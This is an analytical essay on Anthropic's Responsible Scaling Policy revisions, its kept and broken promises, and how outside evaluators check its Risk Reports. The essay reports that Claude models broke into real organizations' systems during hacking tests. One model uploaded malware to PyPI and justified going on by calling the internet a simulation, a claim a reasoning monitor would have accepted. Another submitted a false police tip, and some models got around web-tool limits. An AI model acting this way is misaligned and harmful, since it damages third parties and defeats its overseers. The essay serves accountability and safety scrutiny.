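The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with dates, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't reach it. It keeps old goals in an archive, with their original wording. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records, for example, a goal to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic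 set a target date of January 1, 2027 and declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026. Readers can easily use the archive to check whether a goal has changed, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has met the goal.

When Anthropic promised to keep ASL-3 protections, the filters were still off on its contractor platforms. The text of the promise therefore establishes little about whether the protections were in place.

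On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing a researcher, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, under which a model would have to compress two years of AI progress into one. This is a clear case of a company moving a line it was about to reach. Anthropic gained less from the change than it might seem, because it had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and had published one for Opus 4.6 on February 10. But it was no longer obliged to show that the risks were acceptable.

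### Why Anthropic did it, and what people made of it

Anthropic's reasons were mostly disappointments it had identified when reviewing its original theory of change: thresholds were ambiguous, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some safeguards were more than any company could manage alone. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The underlying problem was that rivals might not pause if Anthropic did. Karnofsky also argues more broadly against rigid commitments.

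Williams and Freund report another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger enormous costs or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Removing the penalty should make its risk assessments more honest. This is probably true, but it is an odd argument for leaving Anthropic in charge of the assessments. If the consequences distort Anthropic's judgment, an outside body could decide when a model crosses the threshold, and the pause could stay.

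The argument about rivals is harder to judge. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a unilateral promise was meant to hold whatever they did. But the prospect of regulation had changed by 2026. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how the environment would develop. That is a real reason to revise a policy, and outsiders can check it because they can see that Congress has not passed strict AI safety laws.

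Anthropic announced this change itself and explained it to TIME, which reported that the company was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that it was a U-turn. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected the reactions, and few of the critics thought Anthropic should pause just because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old RSP "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them in advance, so that they could not back out later.

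Mowshowitz takes much the same view. He thanks Anthropic for saying openly that it would not keep its commitments, but thinks it broke them in a way that will make future agreements harder. He also answers the defence that the old policy always had an escape clause, pointing out that version 2.0 required a rival to have reached the threshold first, or to be about to, while version 3.0 lets Anthropic get there first.

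Anthropic's employees did not all give the same answer. Hubinger said he had claimed only that the RSP was clear about where the lines were, not that they would never move. Drake Thomas, who thinks version 3.0 is a substantial improvement, conceded that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He wrote that this was poor judgment and deserved criticism.

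The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas replied that there was no single moment, but that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the public commitment still in its opening sentence. Employees therefore had more than a year's warning that Anthropic might drop the commitment, while outsiders who relied on it found out the day Anthropic dropped it.

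Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive as they read more closely. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. It could also drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third option. Risk Reports cover models used inside the company, no existing safeguard got weaker, and the Roadmap describes steps towards security standards that the old policy had left vague.

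Their change of mind is good evidence that version 3.0 is better than the headlines suggested. It is weaker evidence that a pause would have been worth little, since they worried less about losing it partly because they already doubted Anthropic would ever pause. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The world would also have learned something from a pause that it can't learn from a paragraph in a Risk Report. They add that Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that it is still "grading its own homework".

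Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on open reporting, but feared that without thresholds that can halt development, the danger might rise slowly with no single moment that causes alarm.

Version 3.0 has a mixed record on the four questions. Anthropic explained the changes at length, but gave outsiders no advance notice and published no redline. Its reasons concern the policy's purpose. The company gained a great deal of freedom and gave up some privacy in return. Ending the pause commitment was fairly close to what contract lawyers call anticipatory breach, which means telling the other party ahead of time that you won't perform. The RSP isn't a contract and always allowed for amendment, but people had taken jobs and defended the company because of what they understood it to promise, and for them the promise was broken.

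### After version 3.0

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, each time with a redline:

| Version | Took effect | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
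| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Rewrites the AI research threshold again; cuts the guaranteed readership of the full Risk Report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people; requires Anthropic to mark redactions |

Readers prompted the clarifications in version 3.1, which is how Anthropic hoped the system would work. Version 3.2 is a clear improvement because it gives power over reviews to people with no stake in the company.

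Version 3.3 broadened its threshold in one respect and narrowed it in another. The old wording covered models that could significantly help an expert-backed team make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The new wording includes weapons only as bad as COVID-19, but it requires that the model be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Mowshowitz, reviewing the August Risk Report, accepted expert replacement as a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic would look only at that path. The change matters because Anthropic's September finding that Mythos 5.1 could not replace such experts leaves open whether the model could significantly help them.

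The AI research threshold has changed most often. Meeting it under version 3.4 requires AI progress to run at double its previous rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Because progress multiplies, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms that are 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is a factor of 9, and two years' progress in one year is a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

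Anthropic also added the condition that progress must be faster than its earlier pace. If AI research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools kept it at the old pace, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but this wouldn't count under version 3.4. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect that. The reasoning is sound, but the change took effect on July 8, and the August Risk Report assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15, a week later.

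In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. The figure was so close that the result depended on the threshold's exact wording. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared METR's findings with the wording of version 3.4 and concluded that the models had crossed the threshold.

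Anthropic's prospectus for its planned public share sale described the threshold as a risk to investors. In early November, the company wrote there that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it amended the prospectus to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner noticed the change by comparing three successive versions of the paragraph, and found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

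This counts partly in Anthropic's favor, because a company that had narrowed the threshold to avoid crossing it would be unlikely to declare it crossed four months later based on a forecast. But Williams and Freund note that the new threshold is how Anthropic used to describe its highest level of AI research capability, the level at which its old promise to hold back would have mattered most. Version 3.0 removed that promise less than nine months before Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold. Crossing it now commits Anthropic to security research, thorough records of its AI development and, in some cases, outside review of its Risk Reports, but doesn't commit it to stop.

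Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security could keep up, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a significant cost, and this may turn out to be such a case. The pause is good evidence of the leadership's intentions, but it is hard to check as a commitment because it covers only general release and no published rule sets what would end it. Amodei also wrote in a November essay that he believes AI can be built safely and, in brackets, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he attached no threshold to that promise. Version 3.4 was still the current text when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on December 2.

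### The Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published a second safety document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the laws in California, New York and Europe that require one. It chose to keep the two documents separate rather than submit the RSP. The RSP explains that laws define "catastrophic risk" by specific thresholds, while the RSP uses the words in their plain meaning and concentrates on the dangers Anthropic considers most important.

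There is a good case for keeping Anthropic's voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. The policy can be more ambitious if missing a goal isn't an offence. If it were, lawyers would probably have pressed Anthropic to cut anything it wasn't certain to achieve. The drawback is that Anthropic's most impressive promises are in the policy, which it is free to rewrite, rather than in the framework, which contains the promises it owes to a government. This is behind Nathan Calvin's complaint that the framework is the weaker of the two. Anyone who praises or criticizes "Anthropic's safety framework" has to say which document they mean, and anyone checking Anthropic's promises has to watch for those that appear in only one.

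### Checking the text as well as the practice

A company could comply perfectly with its own policy by always loosening a rule the week before it applied. Anthropic's yearly outside review would not catch this, because it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, and those procedures let the company change the policy with the board's approval. To catch it, checkers have to keep every version of the policy, compare each with the last, and find out whether any loosened rule was about to apply to the company's models.

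Redlines make changes between versions much easier to find, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing five of them. But the policy page has none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which between them demoted the autonomy threshold, dropped the promise to define ASL-4 and removed the implied pause. A redline of a complete rewrite would be of little use because nearly all the text would be marked as changed. But version 2.1 was a short update, so a redline would have made the deletion easy to see.

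The race to the top also needs promises to last long enough for rivals to respond. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 in advance lasted 18 months, and Meta took 17 months to publish any framework. A competitor moving at Meta's speed would have had about a month to match that promise before Anthropic withdrew it. After seeing this, a competitor might reasonably wait to see whether the next promise lasts before spending money to match it.

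Mowshowitz accepts that a company must sometimes relax its rules, since otherwise it would never dare to make strict ones, but wants a much higher bar when the change responds to a pending event. The RSP currently lets Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A simple fix would be to delay looser rules by, say, 90 days while still letting stricter ones apply at once. Anthropic could still relax a rule, but not in time to help with the case that prompted the change. The narrower security standard of May 2025 would have taken effect in August, after the release of Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model, or admit that it fell short. The July 2026 threshold would have taken effect too late for the August Risk Report.

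## What public scrutiny of Anthropic has found

Anyone with an old copy of the Responsible Scaling Policy can see what Anthropic has since deleted from it. The company's other promises are harder to track because it made some in private conversations and others in letters to officials. Outsiders have still found several times when Anthropic fell short of its promises, and the company has reported other lapses itself.

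### What former employees could say

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticize it. On June 30 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had used similar terms and had forbidden people to reveal them. Anthropic had never specifically promised not to use such terms, but it had promised "externally legible commitments", and former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders whether it keeps them.

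Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed within days that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said some agreements had been unclear about whether people could disclose them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, replied that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden disclosure, though Anthropic had since released him from it. In October the company added a rule to the RSP that such clauses may not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clauses exist.

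The public did not hear about these terms until Anthropic was three years old. Most of the people who knew about them had agreed to keep quiet, which helped keep the lapse hidden.

### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier

The oldest dispute is over whether Anthropic ever promised not to advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed after conversations with Amodei that the company had such a policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern had the same impression after talking to Amodei in October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only its second-best ones and wait for a competitor to move first.

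The first two versions of Claude were behind competitors' best models. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than those models, and it has released many frontier models since. Some employees later said that staying behind had been a priority in the early years but never an explicit commitment.

Nobody has produced a document that settles this. The closest public text is the 2023 account of Anthropic's strategy, which says the company held back the first Claude but doesn't promise to hold back later models. Two people having the same impression makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, but it doesn't show whether Amodei made a promise, described a plan that later changed, or left his listeners to assume more than he had said. Anthropic has not issued a correction because it doesn't accept that one is needed. If Moskovitz relied on the assurance when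 he invested, he had no way to hold the company to it.

### The White House commitments

Public text is much easier to monitor. In July 2023 Anthropic and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including promises to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias. In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, noticed that about a week earlier Anthropic had removed these commitments from the part of its website that lists its promises.

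After the news site TechCrunch reported the deletion, Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them. The Midas Project had found a change in what Anthropic displayed, not a broken promise. The change still matters because governments and customers can't ask about a promise they don't know exists. But checking whether Anthropic was keeping the commitments would have required much more than comparing two versions of a web page.

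### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Anthropic has said since 2024 that Congress should override state laws on AI safety only if it passes a very strong federal standard. By September 2026, Anthropic had given a few congressional offices a draft bill that later leaked. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates described themselves as "viscerally angry" and argued that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

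The draft allowed the Commerce Department to ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards, and to support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Critics thought the draft required the department to prove too much. Mowshowitz argued that the government has to be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards, particularly since the company would pick the evaluator, who might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

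Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days of the leak. He defended a meaningful standard of proof as a protection against abuse, but agreed that it shouldn't be so high that the government never uses the power. He conceded more on state law. He said Anthropic would rewrite the draft "to better match the intentions" of its published policy framework, and make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

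This amounts to an admission that what Anthropic asked for in private didn't match what it recommended in public. Since drafts are meant to change, Anthropic may have fixed this one without criticism. But the offices that had it in September were reading the weaker text, and outsiders learned of it in October only because somebody gave it to the press.

### The hacking incidents and the letter to Congress

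On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. The earliest break-in happened in April, according to a letter that Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, and dozens of other members of Congress later sent the company. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection had been left open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests.

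Anthropic began investigating in July after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sealed test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This is a good example of one company's openness changing another's behaviour, although in this case OpenAI went first, rather than Anthropic.

Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Claude had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning, so Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the exercise. Its letter to Congress similarly attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", according to a passage Nathan Calvin quoted in Mowshowitz.

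Anthropic gave a different account on August 31, writing that it did not believe these were "operational issues alone". In a much longer analysis published on September 9, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 used a disposable email address to open an account on PyPI, a public site where programmers get add-on code for Python, and uploaded a package containing malware. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used login details leaked from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database.

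To test whether the model had really been confused, Anthropic's researchers reran it from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. They found no sign that it had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to evade oversight. The letter was therefore wrong about misalignment in general but closer to the truth about goals.

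Anthropic revised its account about six weeks after the first disclosure. Calvin calls this walking the letter back, which seems fair, though Anthropic's September analysis explicitly corrects the July report and doesn't mention the letter. Anthropic had already changed its account when Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) appeared on September 2. Casar had a different complaint, that Anthropic had not released the logs or said how often models used inside the company had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year.

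Anthropic had also assured Congress that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented all three incidents. Casar replied that nobody outside could evaluate this while the company withheld the logs. A week later Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript and reported new tests of the safeguards. In these tests, the hacking filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, which supports Anthropic's statement to Congress. But a newer monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic ran these tests on its own safeguards, but the published transcript at least lets other people try to repeat one of them.

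Anthropic also found a fourth incident because it had to assemble a complete record for METR, which was going to investigate independently. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August while gathering the files, before METR had examined anything, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

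### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described less serious behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and called the real-world impact minimal.

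The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in the tip form on a police page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page did not describe a perpetrator. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

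The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days by the dates in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which reports that Claude submitted the tip on July 18 and Anthropic told the police on October 7. The police then found the tip in their own records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. They had no reason to look for it before then, so it is hard to see how a journalist or researcher would have found it.

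Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, and said it was changing its training. It's less clear which promise it had broken, since no published commitment covered web forms. The lapse was in supervision, and the police complained mainly about how long Anthropic took to notice and tell them.

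### Lapses inside Anthropic's own systems

Anthropic has disclosed several failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Its own review of the policy's first year found the late and incomplete tests that it reported with RSP 2.0 in October 2024. It also found the missing filters on its contractor platforms, and disclosed the problem about four months after fixing it.

An outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover a second problem on the same platforms, The Next Web reported. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used it for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without blocking filters for biology, while Anthropic was supposed to be restricting Mythos to selected partners. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, and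 the public found out in August.

The August 31 post also disclosed a training failure. Anthropic tries not to train models on their written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide what they are doing. In spring 2026 it discovered that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to train on that reasoning anyway. It had also produced training environments (the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error) faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or ways to earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

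### Promises that held

In the best-documented case of Anthropic keeping a promise, it told the Pentagon that it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and it lost a customer as a result. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) describes how Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. The administration also blocked Claude from government contracts.

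Outsiders rarely get such good evidence that a company has kept its word, and this evidence came from an opponent. If Anthropic had been willing to waive its limits in private, Hegseth would have had every reason to reveal it. Instead he punished the company for keeping them. The dispute doesn't show how the military had used Claude before. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reports that several advocacy groups asked Congress to obtain documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies, including Anthropic. The groups argued that people should not have to rely on a private company to protect their rights.

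Josh Gottheimer, a House Democrat, supported Anthropic in this dispute and criticized its security in the same letter. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported that source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had just leaked for the second time. The leak isn't very reassuring, but it doesn't show that Anthropic failed to meet the RSP's security standard, which is about protecting model weights.

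Anthropic has also kept several smaller promises to report back. On August 31 it promised to share more about the hacking incidents within weeks, and it did so nine days later. It then promised to publish regularly about its models' behaviour, and the October 9 report followed. It said it would examine a separate incident from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions on the open internet in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on October 23, the same day as an independent report from the institute, so readers could compare the two.

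The full list of kept promises is probably much longer, but outsiders can't confirm most of it. For example, the Claude Opus 4 system card states that Anthropic tested the model before release in line with its RSP commitments. That may well be true, but it is the company's own account and still needs independent checking.

### Who found what

This table sorts the lapses and disputes by who found them and by whether Anthropic had started to correct them when they became public:

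| Found by | Correction began before publicity | Correction followed publicity | No agreed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late or incomplete tests; missing contractor filters; flawed training environments; false police tip | Its account of the hacking incidents | |
| Current or former staff | | Release of former employees from non-disparagement terms | |
| Outsiders | Contractors' misuse of a key | White House commitments; draft bill | Assurances about the frontier |

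Some of these placements are debatable. Habryka made the non-disparagement terms public, but he probably learned of them from people who had signed them. Anthropic corrected its late testing partly by loosening the deadline.

A company that discovers a problem can wait until it has a fix to disclose it, while a critic usually publishes as soon as the evidence is good enough. So even if Anthropic worked equally hard on every problem, the table would look much as it does, with Anthropic seeming prompt about problems it finds itself and slow about problems that others find.

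Outside critics have been good at catching changes in what Anthropic writes, but they have learned of failures in its systems mainly from insiders, leakers or Anthropic itself. The kind of evidence has mattered more than who was looking. The Midas Project noticed a missing section on a public website in about a week. The misconfigured filters lasted eleven months, and the January hacking incident stayed hidden for about seven, with the evidence in Anthropic's own files.

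These cases are also a sample, and nobody knows what share of the total they represent. Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then making a second. If most of the second catch is already marked, the lake probably doesn't hold many more. Anthropic's two searches for hacking incidents allow a similar estimate. The first found 3 incidents. The second, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts, found 4, including the same 3. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that Anthropic has found nearly all the incidents of that severity in those transcripts. But the estimate assumes that the searches were independent, and both relied on AI to read the transcripts, so the second might have missed a case for the same reason the first did.

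The method doesn't work for the table as a whole. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic and outsiders never found the same lapse independently, and with no overlap the formula gives no upper limit on the total. Some of this lack of overlap is expected, since outsiders search public documents and Anthropic searches its own systems. But without any overlap, the length of the list is very weak evidence of how many lapses remain undiscovered.

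Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review a draft of part of its August Risk Report using internal documents and messages. The review noted that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out of the report.

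Comparing companies by their number of known lapses would be misleading, because companies differ in how much they disclose. If one company has 10 lapses and discloses 8, while another has 30 and discloses 3, the first is much safer and more honest but has the longer public list of failures. The Next Web noted in August that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's long list is therefore partly a result of its openness, although openness doesn't excuse the lapses.

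It is also hard to know how many corrections the critics caused. If McCandlish's dates are right, Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms a month before Habryka's post, but after the scandal at OpenAI. It changed its account of the hacking incidents while members of Congress were demanding answers, but its researchers were investigating anyway. The critics' influence is clearest in the draft bill, where Cimino answered their objections one by one, and the White House commitments, where Anthropic promised the new section in response to the reporting. Both corrections took little work, since they meant rewriting a draft and adding text to a website. More disruptive corrections, such as freezing the training environments for a month and cutting off internet access for evaluations, followed discoveries by Anthropic itself.

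## Evaluators with inside access and what makes their findings credible

Most failures inside Anthropic's systems became public because Anthropic, an insider or a leaker disclosed them. An evaluator with inside access can look for failures directly. But that access usually comes from Anthropic, on terms it helped write, and readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how far to trust the evaluator.

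### What public documents leave out

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of Claude. Anyone can check whether the description makes sense, but somebody has to look at settings and logs to find out whether the monitoring runs on every internal model and every team's tools. Outsiders can at least send a public model a forbidden request and see whether a filter blocks it, but they can't send anything to a model that only employees use.

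The public version of a report can also hide how sure the company was. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up was above 2. The public statement wasn't false, but Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling, and readers could easily have thought the company was well short of it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

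Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the review begins, as when Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while collecting transcripts for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the discovery prompted a wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access.

### Five tests of an evaluator

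An evaluator's findings deserve more trust the better it does on these five tests:

1. **Access.** Can it see the settings, logs and people that bear on the question, and choose for itself what to look at?
2. **Expertise.** Would it recognize a problem, including one that a model was hiding?
3. **Independence.** Would it lose money, friends or future work by reporting something bad?
4. **Freedom to publish.** Can the company block or cut what it writes, and can it tell readers if that happens?
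5. **Ability to continue.** If the company objects to the work, does the work go on?

An evaluator can be very strong on one measure of credibility and weak on another. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how far the model could automate AI research. METR is among the most experienced groups in this field, and it worked under an unpaid agreement. But it had only ten business days with the model, and most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

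In October 2026, Anthropic published a list of four things evaluators need, which match the first four tests. The list omits the fifth, even though Anthropic and Amodei both compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks, and a bank can't remove its examiner.

### Review of Risk Reports under the RSP

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to get a full review from at least one outside organization only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. A report is significantly redacted if people who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term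 Benefit Trust can each declare that a report is significantly redacted.

The terms for reviewers are fairly good. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board, and removes only what the law requires or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the report's evidence and reasoning, and judge whether the public version's redactions were reasonable and whether any affected a point of disagreement. They can't reveal confidential information, such as a model's architecture or cost, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

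The policy also has rules on independence. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers can't be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. The policy doesn't specify who pays for the review, but it advises against using teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

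Access is the weak point. Reviewers get a document, and Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions. With that, they can test the document's argument but can't find out whether its facts are right or complete.

SecureBio, a research organization that works on biological threats, thoroughly reviewed Anthropic's analysis of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that SecureBio received the unredacted chapter on these weapons from the February Risk Report, along with 110 pages of extra material. Over two months, Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions. In July, SecureBio publicly agreed with Anthropic's estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 poses a very small but not negligible risk from known weapons and a low but quite uncertain risk from new kinds.

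A month later, Anthropic disclosed that filters were missing on its contractor platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that this made the company revise its earlier rating for known weapons. Reviewers who ask seventy good questions about a document are still unlikely to discover a platform that was inadvertently left out of it.

The RSP also requires Anthropic to commission a third party, about once a year, to review whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review covers procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer might confirm that the board received a Risk Report on time but wouldn't assess whether the report was right. Such a review could catch late tests like those of 2024, but it is much less likely to catch bad reasoning. The policy also sets no terms for what the reviewer can see or publish.

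Anthropic had not declared any model highly capable when it published the August Risk Report, so it didn't need to have the report reviewed, but it asked METR to review it anyway. METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold that makes review compulsory, a finding it could make only because Anthropic had volunteered. Anthropic has since determined that it meets the threshold, so a heavily redacted Risk Report on highly capable models should now require review.

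### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that the risk from its models is low. Each time, it has agreed with the conclusion but found serious faults in the argument.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. The report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low, partly on the basis of a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of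 the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

The October 20 review covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight". Apart from some experiments of their own, they relied on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, the reviewers made small wording changes and improved their experimental method, but kept all their conclusions.

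According to 春夏冬, the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 15. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were also not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

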